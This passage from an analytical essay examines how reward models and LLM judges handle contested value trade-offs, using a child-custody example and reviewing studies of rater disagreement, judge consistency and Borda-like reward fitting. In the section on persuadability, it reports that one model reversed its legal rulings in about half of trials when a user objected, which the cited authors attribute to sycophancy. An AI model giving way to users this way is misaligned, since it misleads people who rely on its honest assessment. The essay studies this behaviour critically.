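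Developers can learn more from several choices than from one. If raters were indifferent between Plans 1 and 2, the piano teacher should move nearly all of them to Plan 1+. If they still split evenly, indifference is a poor explanation. But they could also split this way if each rater had an exact weight and those weights differed. To tell whether raters find the plans incomparable or just weigh them differently, developers would need to learn more about individual raters, for instance by letting them mark a pair as incomparable. Wang doubts that ordinary raters could use such a label reliably, because few people distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference.

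Wang also sketches a remedy. An agent could contain several reward models with slightly different weights and count one option as better only if every model scored it higher. With one model at w = 0.4 and another at 0.7, the agent would flag Plans 1 and 2 as a hard choice but still rank Plan 1+ above Plan 1. Wang did not test this proposal.

The paper's case for concern is weaker than its case about structure. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary computer programs make choices for them without requiring the programs to notice hard ones. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. But a parent asking for advice about custody can usually wait, so noticing a hard choice is much less risky there.

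### What a single score can still do

A defender of single scores can say that the judge must pick a plan even if neither is better, because the child has to live somewhere. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing the best option from choosing one that is no worse than any other, and either plan meets the second standard. A fixed score also keeps a series of choices consistent. If a court were free to choose whenever two plans are on a par, it could move the child from Plan 1+ to Plan 2 at one hearing and from Plan 2 to Plan 1 at the next. Each order would be defensible, but the child would have moved twice and ended up slightly worse off than at the start. A judge who sticks to one weight avoids this kind of loop, which Chang discusses as a "value pump".

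Consistency is a good reason to settle on some weight, but it doesn't show which weight is right. Having to choose a plan also doesn't make the chosen plan better, so a developer who stores the judge's order as a preference may be recording a preference that doesn't exist. A judge has to pick a plan, but a chatbot can answer without picking one.

A developer can also use a score to guide action without claiming that it describes value. For any fixed rule of behaviour, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) assigns a reward of +1 to the action the rule requires and −1 to any other. This reward produces the behaviour without measuring how good anything is. Similarly, a developer can reward answers for explaining the trade-off and leaving the decision to the parent. The reward model then ranks every answer against every other without ranking the plans.

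I think this is the best of the replies, and it limits what follows from Wang's argument for chatbots.

The developer must still know which choices to call hard, because a chatbot that called every choice hard would be useless to a parent whose former partner is violent. The construction also assumes that the developer already has a rule for what behaviour to reward, but a reward model fitted to raters' picks has no such rule.

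Developers can also keep several scores separate. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model to learn one score per objective from comparisons that include "incomparable" as a label. That label becomes more probable as the difference between two options varies more from one objective to another. Plan 1 scores 3 points higher than Plan 2 on stability and 4 points lower on opportunity, a wide spread. With one permitted choice of the model's settings, the probabilities are about 4% for preferring Plan 1, 10% for preferring Plan 2, 16% for calling them equal and 70% for calling them incomparable.

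The extra scores make learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they want can keep the bowl-shaped loss of the ordinary single-score model, so training may settle on scores that are not the best fit. With two objectives, the labels don't determine which score belongs to which objective, and they determine the size of the conflict between them only up to a scale factor. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the same labels equally well. This would apply to a model that gave a separate score to each of the twelve factors in Minnesota's custody statute.

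Even perfect separate scores would leave Plans 1 and 2 unranked. Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that such methods only defer the problem, since a system that has to act needs a weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision. A parent asking for advice can easily make that decision, but it will affect at least two other people. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz point out in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that hard choices become political when they affect several people with different interests and unequal power.

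## How far judges and language models disagree about custody

If there is no agreed way to weigh stability against opportunity, two judges could send the same child to different homes. Giving many judges the same file and comparing their rulings would show how often this happens. Zambrano reports that recruiting judges for such an experiment proved impractical, partly because they tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. Zambrano instead trained models to imitate the judges.

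### Thirteen French judges

Zambrano collected 18,937 custody rulings from 10,306 cases in the French courts of appeal, counting one ruling per child. Zambrano used the language model Llama 3.3 to extract from the decisions whether each child would live with the mother, the father or both. The data also covered facts such as what each parent had asked for, the child's wishes, any violence, and who lived near the school. French law makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, so Zambrano gave the judges pseudonyms.

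Thirteen judges had each made more than 300 rulings. For each of them, Zambrano trained a "specialist" model on that judge's rulings alone. Zambrano also trained a "generalist" model on the 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. If judges were interchangeable, the generalist should predict a judge's rulings about as well as that judge's specialist does.

The best specialist scored 92.85% and the best generalist 82.63%. These are F1 scores, which combine two measures. For one outcome, such as shared residence, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were correct. Recall is the share of the actual shared-residence rulings that the model found. The formula is

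F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

so the score is high only when both measures are high. Zambrano calculated F1 for each of the three outcomes and took the plain average.

Averaging this way matters because the outcomes are very unequal. Mothers won 67% of the rulings, fathers won 22%, and just over 10% of rulings ordered shared residence. A model that always predicted the mother would be right 67% of the time, but its average F1 would be only about 27% because it would score zero on the other two outcomes. The specialists therefore did not get their scores by always predicting the most common outcome. But a few rulings with rare outcomes can change the average a lot.

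The 92.85% comes from a test on 63 rulings by a single judge in Lyon, "Orillon". The model made three mistakes, each time predicting shared residence when the judge had chosen the mother. Its F1 was 0.96 for mothers, 1 for fathers and 0.82 for shared residence, which Orillon had ordered only seven times in the test set. A different algorithm made one more mistake on the same rulings and scored 90.00%. The first algorithm dropped to 86.54% when Zambrano changed the mix of outcomes in its training data.

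Zambrano tried three algorithms with two training mixes each, so the headline figures compare the best of 78 specialist scores with the best of six generalist scores. Those two figures also come from different algorithms and different test cases, so it is fairer to compare the models on the same judge's cases. With the random forest algorithm, the specialist scored higher than the generalist for all 13 judges, by about five points on average (84.6% against 79.2%). With each of the other two algorithms, the specialist scored higher for nine of the 13. In one of those comparisons, the generalist scored higher on Orillon's cases than Orillon's own model did (88.59% against 86.54%).

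The specialists have an advantage, but it may not come from the judges' personal habits, because a specialist also learns about one court and one period. In mainland France, the share of rulings for the mother ranged from 59% in Bourges to 74% in Montpellier, and families in the two places may differ. Cases also don't always reach judges at random. In a study of asylum decisions that Zambrano reviews, vulnerable claimants came disproportionately before the strictest judges.

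Siblings could also give the specialists an unfair advantage. Zambrano held back 20% of each judge's rulings for testing, but does not describe keeping siblings' rulings in the same set. If a specialist was trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's, it had in effect already seen the case, and the generalist had not. Another weakness is that Llama took the facts of each case from the decision itself. Judges write their decisions after making up their minds, and may describe a family in a way that supports the result. Zambrano checked the outcomes Llama recorded against 500 hand-labelled rulings, but did not check the facts it recorded.

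Some models trained on a single judge's rulings also did surprisingly well on other judges' cases. The random forest for a judge in Besançon scored 92.14% on the rulings of a judge in Réunion, whose own model scored only 84.68%. With only 72 test rulings, the gap may be due to chance, which is a reason not to read much into any single score.

Zambrano's results make it likely that French judges differ somewhat. They also suggest that the judges often agree, since the best generalist correctly predicted 87.5% of the rulings in its own test without knowing who the judge was. Much of this agreement comes from what the parents request, because French judges may only grant what someone has asked for. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the child's wishes from the data, the generalist's F1 fell from 79% to 61%. Removing facts about the parents' behaviour, such as violence and neglect,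 made almost no difference.

### A violent parent called Adam or Eve

It is much easier to give the same case many times to a language model than to a judge. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models, mostly small and cheap ones, to divide the care of two children between their parents under Czech law. Both parents work full time and earn similar salaries, and one took parental leave when the children were young. One version of the case calls the parents Adam and Eve, and the other calls them Parent1 and Parent2. Eve and Parent2 took the leave.

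Harašta and colleagues then gave one parent one of nine problems: depression, heroin use, heavy drinking, secret debts, all-night gaming, violence towards the children, violence towards the other parent, excessive control over the children, or moving the children to Prague without consent. They ran each combination 20 times on each model. Of the 2,880 queries, 2,494 produced a usable answer.

The table shows the average percentage of time that each model gave to a parent who had repeatedly injured the other parent.

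| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1.9 | 22.2 | 14.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.3 | 67.9 | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 35.3 | 41.1 | 33.7 | 39.5 |

Gemini's figures hardly changed with the name. Llama gave Eve about six points more than Adam, but it also gave Parent2 about six points more than Parent1, so the parental leave or the order of the parents is a more likely cause than the name. GPT-5 nano's answers for Eve varied so widely that their average means little.

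Claude Haiku stood out by giving about 30% to each neutral parent and to a violent Adam, but 68% to a violent Eve. Harašta and colleagues ran no significance tests and call their results preliminary, so the many small gaps in their data may be due to chance. But chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap of 41 points when the answers for each parent typically varied by only about five points.

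A recording error is more plausible. Haiku had to give the percentage of time the children should spend with each parent, but the prompt didn't specify which parent to list first. Suppose Haiku answered that Adam should have 70% and Eve 30%, and the program that processed the answers recorded the 70 as Eve's. A violent Eve would then appear to receive 70%, close to the reported 67.9%. The figures for excessive control fit the same pattern, since Parent2 received 38.4%, which would become 61.6% if reversed, close to Eve's reported average of 60.0%. For violence towards the children, Eve's average was 66.6% with a standard deviation of 34, the kind of wide spread we would expect if the program had reversed only some of the answers.

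The program can't have reversed every answer about Eve, though, because some of her results are believable. She received 5% of the child's time when she used heroin and 30% when she drank heavily. For only some answers to be reversed, Haiku would have to have listed the parents in a different order for different problems. It may have, but Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the full text of successful answers, so the stored results can't show whether it did. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with a fixed answer format before using it as evidence that Haiku favours violent mothers.

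### When the better advocate wins

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, deliberately chose 15 hard cases, all appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. They did not select custody cases, but a split appeal is a natural version of the experiment Zambrano could not run, because several experienced judges considered the same dispute and reached different conclusions. Since every case has a dissent, the sample cannot show how often judges disagree.

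Suttle and Lillis had four models act as advocates and write 1,200 arguments, then tested 20 LLM judges, some of which were the same model with different settings. Each LLM judge read the facts and one argument for each side, by different advocates, and named a winner. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the LLM judge.

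Some of this influence is proper. Courts listen to argument because an advocate may notice something the judge has missed. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocate models a summary of the arguments from the real case and matched each against the same model without the summary. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, mostly by a small margin, so legal content had some effect. But the LLM judges also responded to features that people did not value. They consistently found an older model, GPT-4o, the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, hardly more than chance would produce.

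The order of the arguments mattered too. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the two parties around, the winner changed in 11% of trials for the steadiest LLM judges and in 58% for the least steady, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. That model also produced the 63% at the bottom of the range for the stronger advocate. Its rulings were so erratic that a better argument made little difference to them, so the low figure is not a sign of independent judgment.

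A parent who asks a chatbot about custody will usually present only one side. Suttle and Lillis tested something close to this. They had each LLM judge decide on the facts alone, then showed it an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its ruling in 11% of trials when the argument came in a fresh prompt and in 55% when it came as a user's reply to the earlier ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models acquire when companies train them to be helpful. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also with its larger budget, changed its ruling in only 7% and 10% of trials, respectively, so not all strong models share this weakness.

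### Experts choosing between research proposals

AI safety research has a similar problem, because there is often no answer key for whether a proposed project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experts agree about such proposals, and whether discussion helps. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

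Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. The preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion and 49% of the time across all 353 preferences after it, when guessing would have given 50%. Discussion alone had not brought the researchers closer to colleagues who weren't part of the conversation. After discussion, agreement was higher, at 68%, among the preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, but there were only 65 of these.

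For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these gold labels 77% of the time. Agreement would be lower on random pairs, because the 92 comparisons in the benchmark are fairly clear. Each gold label also comes from one person's scores rather than the more usual majority vote.

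Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 results, matched 60% of the labels, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. The models did poorly partly because they put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, against the instructions in their rubric. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

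A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The transcripts partly support that doubt. Some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread the text, which more time would probably have prevented. Others were about how well a technique would work, and another ten minutes of reading would not necessarily resolve them.

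### What disagreement and agreement can prove

People can disagree even about questions that have a clear answer. To check Llama's work, Zambrano asked law students to read the appeal decisions and record what the trial court had ordered. The orders were a matter of record, but the students correctly identified only 66 of the 110 in favour of the father. The documents often described several earlier orders, and the students lost track of which one counted. In the study by Suttle and Lillis, two assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 texts and agreed on the number in only one, because one assistant was using a broader definition of an argument. The students made mistakes and the assistants interpreted a vague term differently, so neither disagreement was about contested values.

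None of these studies gave custody judges the same facts and definitions to see whether they would still choose differently. We can't tell from Zambrano's data whether French judges differ over values, differ over forecasts, or see different kinds of families. Mnookin's case for indeterminacy therefore still rests on his premises about prediction and values, not on a measured rate of disagreement.

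Agreement is no easier to interpret than disagreement. A judge who always chose the mother would agree with two thirds of the French rulings, and a panel of such judges would be unanimous. In the Czech experiment, the four models' average answer gave Eve more time than Adam for eight of the nine problems. If the models learned that tendency from similar training text, a majority vote among them would reproduce it. Judges can also agree without comparing the two homes, for example when only one parent has asked for the child to live with them.

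Researchers can often learn more by changing something that should not matter, such as the parents' names or the order of the arguments, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, something other than the child's interests is affecting the decision, and researchers can tell this without knowing which home is better. If Haiku really did give a violent parent more time for being called Eve, that is a mistake on any view of what children need. Passing such a test proves much less, because a judge who always chose the parent with the bigger house would also pass.

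## How to ask raters when several answers are reasonable

Zambrano's data contain one outcome per child, so nobody can tell which judges would also have accepted a different outcome. Developers usually lose the same information when they collect ratings, because they use a forced choice, which makes a rater pick exactly one answer about the two plans even if both seem reasonable. But a developer, unlike a researcher working from old rulings, can change the question.

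In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) identified what is lost when raters must choose a single answer. They call an item indeterminate if more than one rating could reasonably be correct because context is missing, a definition is vague or people really disagree.

### From a rater's views to a single tick

Suppose a developer shows 100 raters the answer recommending Plan 2 and asks whether it is good advice, yes or no. In the framework of Guerdan and colleagues, each rater has a stable response set, which is all the options the rater would consistently endorse after careful reading. Here the set could be only "yes", only "no", or both. A rater might accept both because the advice suits a parent who cares most about schooling but not one who cares most about continuity.

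Two things then come between the rater's views and the data. The rater may make an error, for example by overlooking a reason to accept "no". After that, a rater who still accepts both options has to choose one. In symbols,

O = F(Eθ)

where θ (theta) lists the share of raters with each stable response set. E contains the probabilities that a rater with one stable set will report another by mistake, so Eθ lists the shares after errors. F contains the probabilities that a rater with a given set will pick each option, and O is the result, the shares of "yes" and "no" that the developer sees.

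Suppose 40 of 100 raters accept only "yes", 10 accept only "no" and 50 accept both, and nobody makes an error. If the 50 who accept both pick "no" four times in five, "yes" gets 50% of the vote. If they pick "yes" four times in five, it gets 80%. An instruction to be strict might produce the first result, and a habit of being generous might produce the second. In both cases 90 raters accept "yes" and 60 accept "no", but a developer who goes by majority vote would find a tie in the first case and a clear gold label in the second.

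Rater errors also change the numbers. If 5 of the 50 raters who would accept both answers overlook the case for "no", then 45 raters accept only "yes", 10 accept only "no" and 45 accept both. The "yes" vote becomes 54% or 81%, depending on how the raters who accept both choose.

The developer cannot work backwards from the vote to the raters' response sets. A 50% "yes" vote would also result if half the raters accepted only "yes" and the other half only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, the vote reveals the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has its own option. The yes-or-no question has three possible response sets but only two options, so many values of θ fit the same vote.

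One extra number would be enough to recover the share of raters who accept "yes". Guerdan and colleagues call it β (beta), the probability that a rater who picked "no" would also have accepted "yes". In the first case, 40 of the 50 raters who picked "no" accept both answers, so β is 0.8. In the second, 10 of the 20 who picked "no" accept both, so β is 0.5. Adding these raters to those who picked "yes" gives 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90 in the first case and 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 90 in the second.

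### Choosing the wrong LLM judge

Developers use human ratings to decide which LLM judge to trust, usually by picking the model that agrees with people most often. Forced choices can lead them to pick the wrong one. Suppose half of people vote "yes" on the answer about Plan 2, as in the first case above. Judge X has the same response sets as the people but says "yes" in 80% of its runs when it must choose. Judge Y accepts only "yes" in half its runs and only "no" in the other half. On forced choices, Y matches the people perfectly and X is 30 points off. But if the developer wants to block any advice that fewer than 70% of people would accept, X would correctly let this answer through and Y would block it.

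Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, built from existing datasets, on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Nine commercial models acted as judges and rated the items in both formats. For each measure of agreement with people, Guerdan and colleagues picked the top-scoring judge and tested how well it matched people's decisions about which outputs to block and how well it estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen on forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen on response sets. In one example on their code page, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth in the forced-choice ranking.

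The 31% is a worst case. How much damage forced choices do in practice depends on β in people, which the experiments did not measure. The datasets held only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets, using a range of β values they had measured in the models. Those values varied widely, for example from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. When they set the human β below about 0.2 or 0.3, the best of the forced-choice methods did nearly as well as response sets.

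They also assumed that β is the same for every item in a task, which seems unlikely for custody advice. Raters who reject an answer that leaves a child with a violent adult would rarely accept it as a second choice, but many who pick Plan 1 might also accept Plan 2.

Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate how ratings in one format convert to the other. Judges chosen using that estimate did almost as well as judges chosen with full information. A developer who has only forced choices can at least compare the whole split of votes, such as 60 to 40, rather than just the majority's pick.

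### Ties, reasons and options that raters may not understand

Guerdan and colleagues' simplest advice is to specify the task fully by adding a clearly defined "maybe" to a yes-or-no question or a "tie" to a comparison. In the example, a third option for raters who would accept either answer would have shown the 40, 10 and 50 directly. For the two plans, the extra option is hard to define because raters can decline to choose for several reasons.

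| Format | What the rater can record | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | One preferred answer | Would the rater have accepted the other? |
| Tie | No preference | Are the answers equally good, or is the rater stuck? |
| "Both reasonable" | Both answers are acceptable | Is one of them still better? |
| "Cannot be compared" | Neither is better and they are not equal | Did the rater understand the label? |
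| Reasons | What the rater thought important | Did the stated reason produce the choice? |
| Confidence | How sure the rater is | Is the doubt about facts or about values? |

"Both reasonable" is probably the easiest alternative to a forced choice, since the rater can judge each answer separately. Raters might tick it every time, but Guerdan and colleagues reply that forcing a single choice only hides the uncertainty. Their reply holds for raters who believe both answers are reasonable, but not for those who tick "both" to finish sooner. A developer can catch raters who do this by mixing in easy cases, such as the violent parent, where ticking "both" is a mistake.

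Guerdan and colleagues expect response sets to take less time on simple questions, because raters don't have to settle on a single choice, and more time when there are many options. They say this needs more research. They also found that developers can still use hastily collected response sets to rank LLM judges reliably, since the raters' errors affect the comparison with every judge. A developer who wants to know what share of people accept an answer still needs careful raters.

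The higher agreement on strongly held preferences in *TASTE* suggests that confidence ratings carry some information. But a rater may be unsure which of the two plans is better because they don't know whether the child will settle, or because stability and opportunity are hard to weigh against each other, and a single confidence score doesn't distinguish these reasons.

"Cannot be compared" would be the most informative label if raters could distinguish it from a tie or from their own uncertainty. Wang is reasonably sceptical that they can, but a developer can get most of the same information by asking two ordinary questions instead.

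The first question is whether keeping the piano teacher would settle the matter in favor of Plan 1. If the rater thought the plans exactly equal, it should. A rater who remains undecided is either torn or unsure of the facts, so the developer then asks whether knowing for certain how the child would get on at the new school would decide it. If it would, the doubt is about facts; otherwise it is about values. These questions can't distinguish a rater for whom no weight is correct from one who thinks there is a correct weight but hasn't found it, which was the dispute between Dworkin and his opponents. The developer can treat the two raters alike, because more facts about the family will not change their answers.

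### Scores for one answer at a time

Replacing comparisons with separate scores from an LLM judge, say from 1 to 10, and treating equal scores as ties works badly because the judge often gives the same answer different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Each model scored every response ten times. Even the most consistent models gave a response its most frequent score only 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time.

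The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Two of the models gave even the worse responses average scores between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied the two responses in about 42%. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to about 27%. A tie that disappears on a finer scale can't have been a judgement that the two responses were equally good.

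*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found that LLM judges' scores vary between runs and are "almost arbitrary in the worst case". In the Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, one model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored clarity alone, and 4 when it also scored other criteria. Newer models still differ in how severely they score, and Apollo Research (2026) got better results from combining different judges than from asking one judge repeatedly.

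Averaging the scores a model might give removes part of the instability. Before the model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. If it gives 8 a probability of 60% and 7 a probability of 40%, the average is 7.6, which is the same every time and rarely produces a tie. Girrbach and colleagues found that such averages matched or beat ordinary scores at picking the better response. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, report that the average consistently did better than the single most likely score.

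For the two plans, this remedy can hide a conflict. A judge that puts all its probability on a score of 6 for the answer about Plan 2 and a judge that splits it evenly between 3 and 9 both average 6, although only the second shows any sign of a conflict. Girrbach and colleagues also left tied pairs out of their benchmarks, so they measured the improvement only where one response was clearly preferred. Running a forced choice ten times gives a better estimate of O, but it doesn't reveal the model's response set, so the developer still has to ask the model for every option it would accept.

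### Can a model say which criteria need judgement?

Some criteria need none of this extra questioning. A few lines of code can check whether an answer gives the right distance to the new school, but not whether it fairly explains what the child would lose. A developer with a long rubric might ask a model to sort the criteria into those that a fixed procedure can check and those that need judgment.

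Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested four models on this sorting task, with 832 criteria from six sources. Rhodes measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On clear cases, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 criteria from the European Union's AI Act and the rules of FINRA, which regulates American brokers, it was between 0.20 and 0.50.

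One of Rhodes's examples is a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but someone has to judge what is "material". If a model wrongly labels that part as checkable by code, the firm will certify its own compliance without anyone having assessed it. The opposite mistake only wastes money on a judge. Developers can't avoid the worse mistake by picking a cautious model, because no model was cautious everywhere. GPT-4o wrongly called 1% of the judgement criteria checkable in the regulations, but 71% in a set of operating rules for an AI agent. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, at 41% and 92%.

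Rhodes argues that the models' disagreement does not express uncertainty about hard cases. The models gave confident, opposing labels and often changed them when Rhodes reworded a criterion without changing its meaning. GPT-4o changed 44% of its labels on borderline criteria, compared with 7% on control items.

The first part of that argument is weak, because Rhodes made the models choose one label without hedging. Two models that would both accept either label could still give opposite answers, just like the 50 raters who accept both "yes" and "no". The answers fit this explanation quite well. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 regulatory criteria checkable, and Llama called 145 checkable, including all but two of those 41. The models seem to agree roughly on which criteria are more checkable but to use different thresholds. One would also expect a model that finds both labels acceptable to change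 labels after a rewording.

Rhodes's better argument comes from an experiment with the instructions. If vagueness were the only problem, a more detailed rubric should have helped. Rhodes added a decision procedure and worked examples, and kappa on the regulations rose to between 0.55 and 0.69. But the models' accuracy fell from 88.8% to 57.7%, because the detailed rubric made them agree more often on wrong labels. For the real regulations, though, the "correct" labels came from a language model, which is a problem because the paper questions whether models can assign them. Rhodes also had a person sort 53 of the FINRA rules, and agreement was again low, with a kappa between 0.34 and 0.48.

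When all four models called a regulatory criterion checkable, they were right 97% of the time. On the agent's operating rules they were right only 83% of the time, because there they tended to make the same mistake. Rhodes therefore uses a unanimous vote only as a first filter. A person or program must then write the check and confirm that its result changes when the relevant facts change but not when only the wording does. A developer could do the same with a custody rubric and send the raters every criterion that fails.

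### A rating form for the two plans

For the two answers about the child, the developer could replace the forced choice with five questions:

1. Does either answer get a fact about the family wrong? Mark the sentence.
2. Which answers would be acceptable advice for this parent? Tick one, both or neither.
3. How likely is the child to settle at the new school? Give a percentage, or a range if you are unsure.
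4. How likely would settling have to be before you accepted Plan 2? How likely before you no longer accepted Plan 1? The two percentages may be the same. Write "never" if even certainty would not be enough.
5. What mattered most to you? Answer in one sentence.

The second question collects the response set. The third and fourth separate the rater's forecast from their values. With the scores used earlier for the two plans, a rater who gives stability a weight of 0.4 should switch to Plan 2 at a 67% chance of settling, and one who gives it a weight of 0.5 should switch at 83%. A rater who finds every weight from 0.4 to 0.5 defensible would give both percentages.

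The table below describes four invented raters. The last column shows what each should accept if they learn that 78% of children settle after a move like this one and adopt that figure as their forecast.

| Rater | Accepts now | Forecast | Accepts Plan 2 from | Drops Plan 1 from | Accepts at 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% | Plan 2 |
| 2 | Plan 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% | Plan 1 |
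| 3 | Both | 75% | 67% | 83% | Both |
| 4 | Both | 50–90% | 67% | 67% | Plan 2 |

In a forced choice, raters 1 and 2 would both have voted for Plan 1, although only rater 1's vote depends on a forecast that evidence could correct. Raters 3 and 4 would both have had to pick arbitrarily, though rater 4 needed a better forecast and rater 3 is torn between the plans even at 78%. They could convey this difference without knowing the word "incomparable".

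Nobody has tested this form, and the fourth question is hard to answer. Many people are uncomfortable with percentages and may write down the first number that comes to mind. The developer can check for that by comparing each rater's answers. If a rater forecasts 60%, would accept Plan 2 only at 80% or higher, and still ticked Plan 2, they have misunderstood something.

The form also takes much longer to fill in than a single click. A developer could use it for a sample of about a hundred items and collect forced choices for the rest, as Guerdan and colleagues suggest for response sets. Each kind of question would need its own sample, because raters who accept either plan for this child may accept only one answer about a child's medicine dose.

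## What a reward model learns from divided raters

Most developers have only forced choices to train on, in which raters had to pick one answer over another. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, even when the raters disagree about values. Fitting those scores determines how the model resolves the disagreement, usually without anyone having decided how it should.

### Sixty raters against forty

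Suppose 100 raters compare Plan 1 and Plan 2. Sixty of them give stability a weight of 0.7, so they score Plan 1 at 7.1 and Plan 2 at 6.2 and favour Plan 1 by 0.9. The other forty give stability a weight of 0.2, so they score the plans at 5.6 and 8.2 and favour Plan 2 by 2.6.

If every rater always clicks on their favourite, Plan 1 gets 60% of the clicks, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.41 above Plan 2.

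But the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each rater sometimes clicks on the other option. On that assumption, a rater who favours Plan 1 by 0.9 picks it 71% of the time, and a rater who favours Plan 2 by 2.6 picks Plan 1 only 7% of the time. The reward model is fitted to the average of these probabilities over all raters, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the pooled win probability:

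0.6 × 0.71 + 0.4 × 0.07 ≈ 0.45

Plan 1 now loses, although nobody's values have changed. The forty have more influence per person because their stronger preference makes them more consistent. If more careful rating halved the noise, Plan 1 would win again with 52%.

The developer cannot tell from the 45% whether the raters are divided, because the same figure would result if all 100 favoured Plan 2 by only 0.18. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys several results of this kind. One is that one comparison per rater is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, though two can be enough under fairly mild conditions.

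Training the chatbot can then exaggerate a small majority. In the ideal case, training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of recommending Plan 1 over Plan 2 by exp(β × gap). The gap is the difference in reward between the plans, and β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original behaviour is weaker. If the chatbot originally recommended each plan half the time and the gap is 0.41, a β of 1 makes it recommend Plan 1 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred that plan. A β of 10 raises this to 98%.

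### Borda count and a third plan

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies the voting rule that this kind of training follows. "Hidden context" is the paper's term for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In one example, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but hurts the poorer students a lot. The hidden context is income in this example and each rater's w in the custody example.

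With unlimited data and no limits on the score it can give each option, the Bradley-Terry model provably ranks options by their Borda count, a measure used in voting. Here, an option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option drawn at random.

At the best fit, slightly raising or lowering an option's score no longer reduces the loss. This happens only when the option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, the option with the higher actual rate must have the higher score.

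With two plans, the Borda count is just the share of clicks. Now add a new Plan 3, which is Plan 2 with a longer drive between the parents' homes. Its stability is 4.8 where Plan 2's is 5, and its opportunity is the same. The sixty rank the plans 1, 2, 3 and the forty rank them 2, 3, 1. If everyone clicks on their favourite, the win rates are:

| | Against Plan 1 | Against Plan 2 | Against Plan 3 | Average |
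|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plan 2 | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Plan 3 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Plan 2 now comes first, although most raters still prefer Plan 1. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters would choose Plan 2 over Plan 1, but only 40% do. Voting theorists call Plan 1 a Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such an option among the defects that reward models inherit from the Borda count.

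Nobody ranks Borda's choice, Plan 2, last, while forty raters rank Plan 1 last. A developer might reasonably want the more widely acceptable plan, but Plan 2 looks widely acceptable only because the list includes a worse version of it. Halpern and colleagues point out that such near-copies are common in training data, since a chatbot may phrase one answer in many ways. The scores can then depend on how often the chatbot produced each kind of answer.

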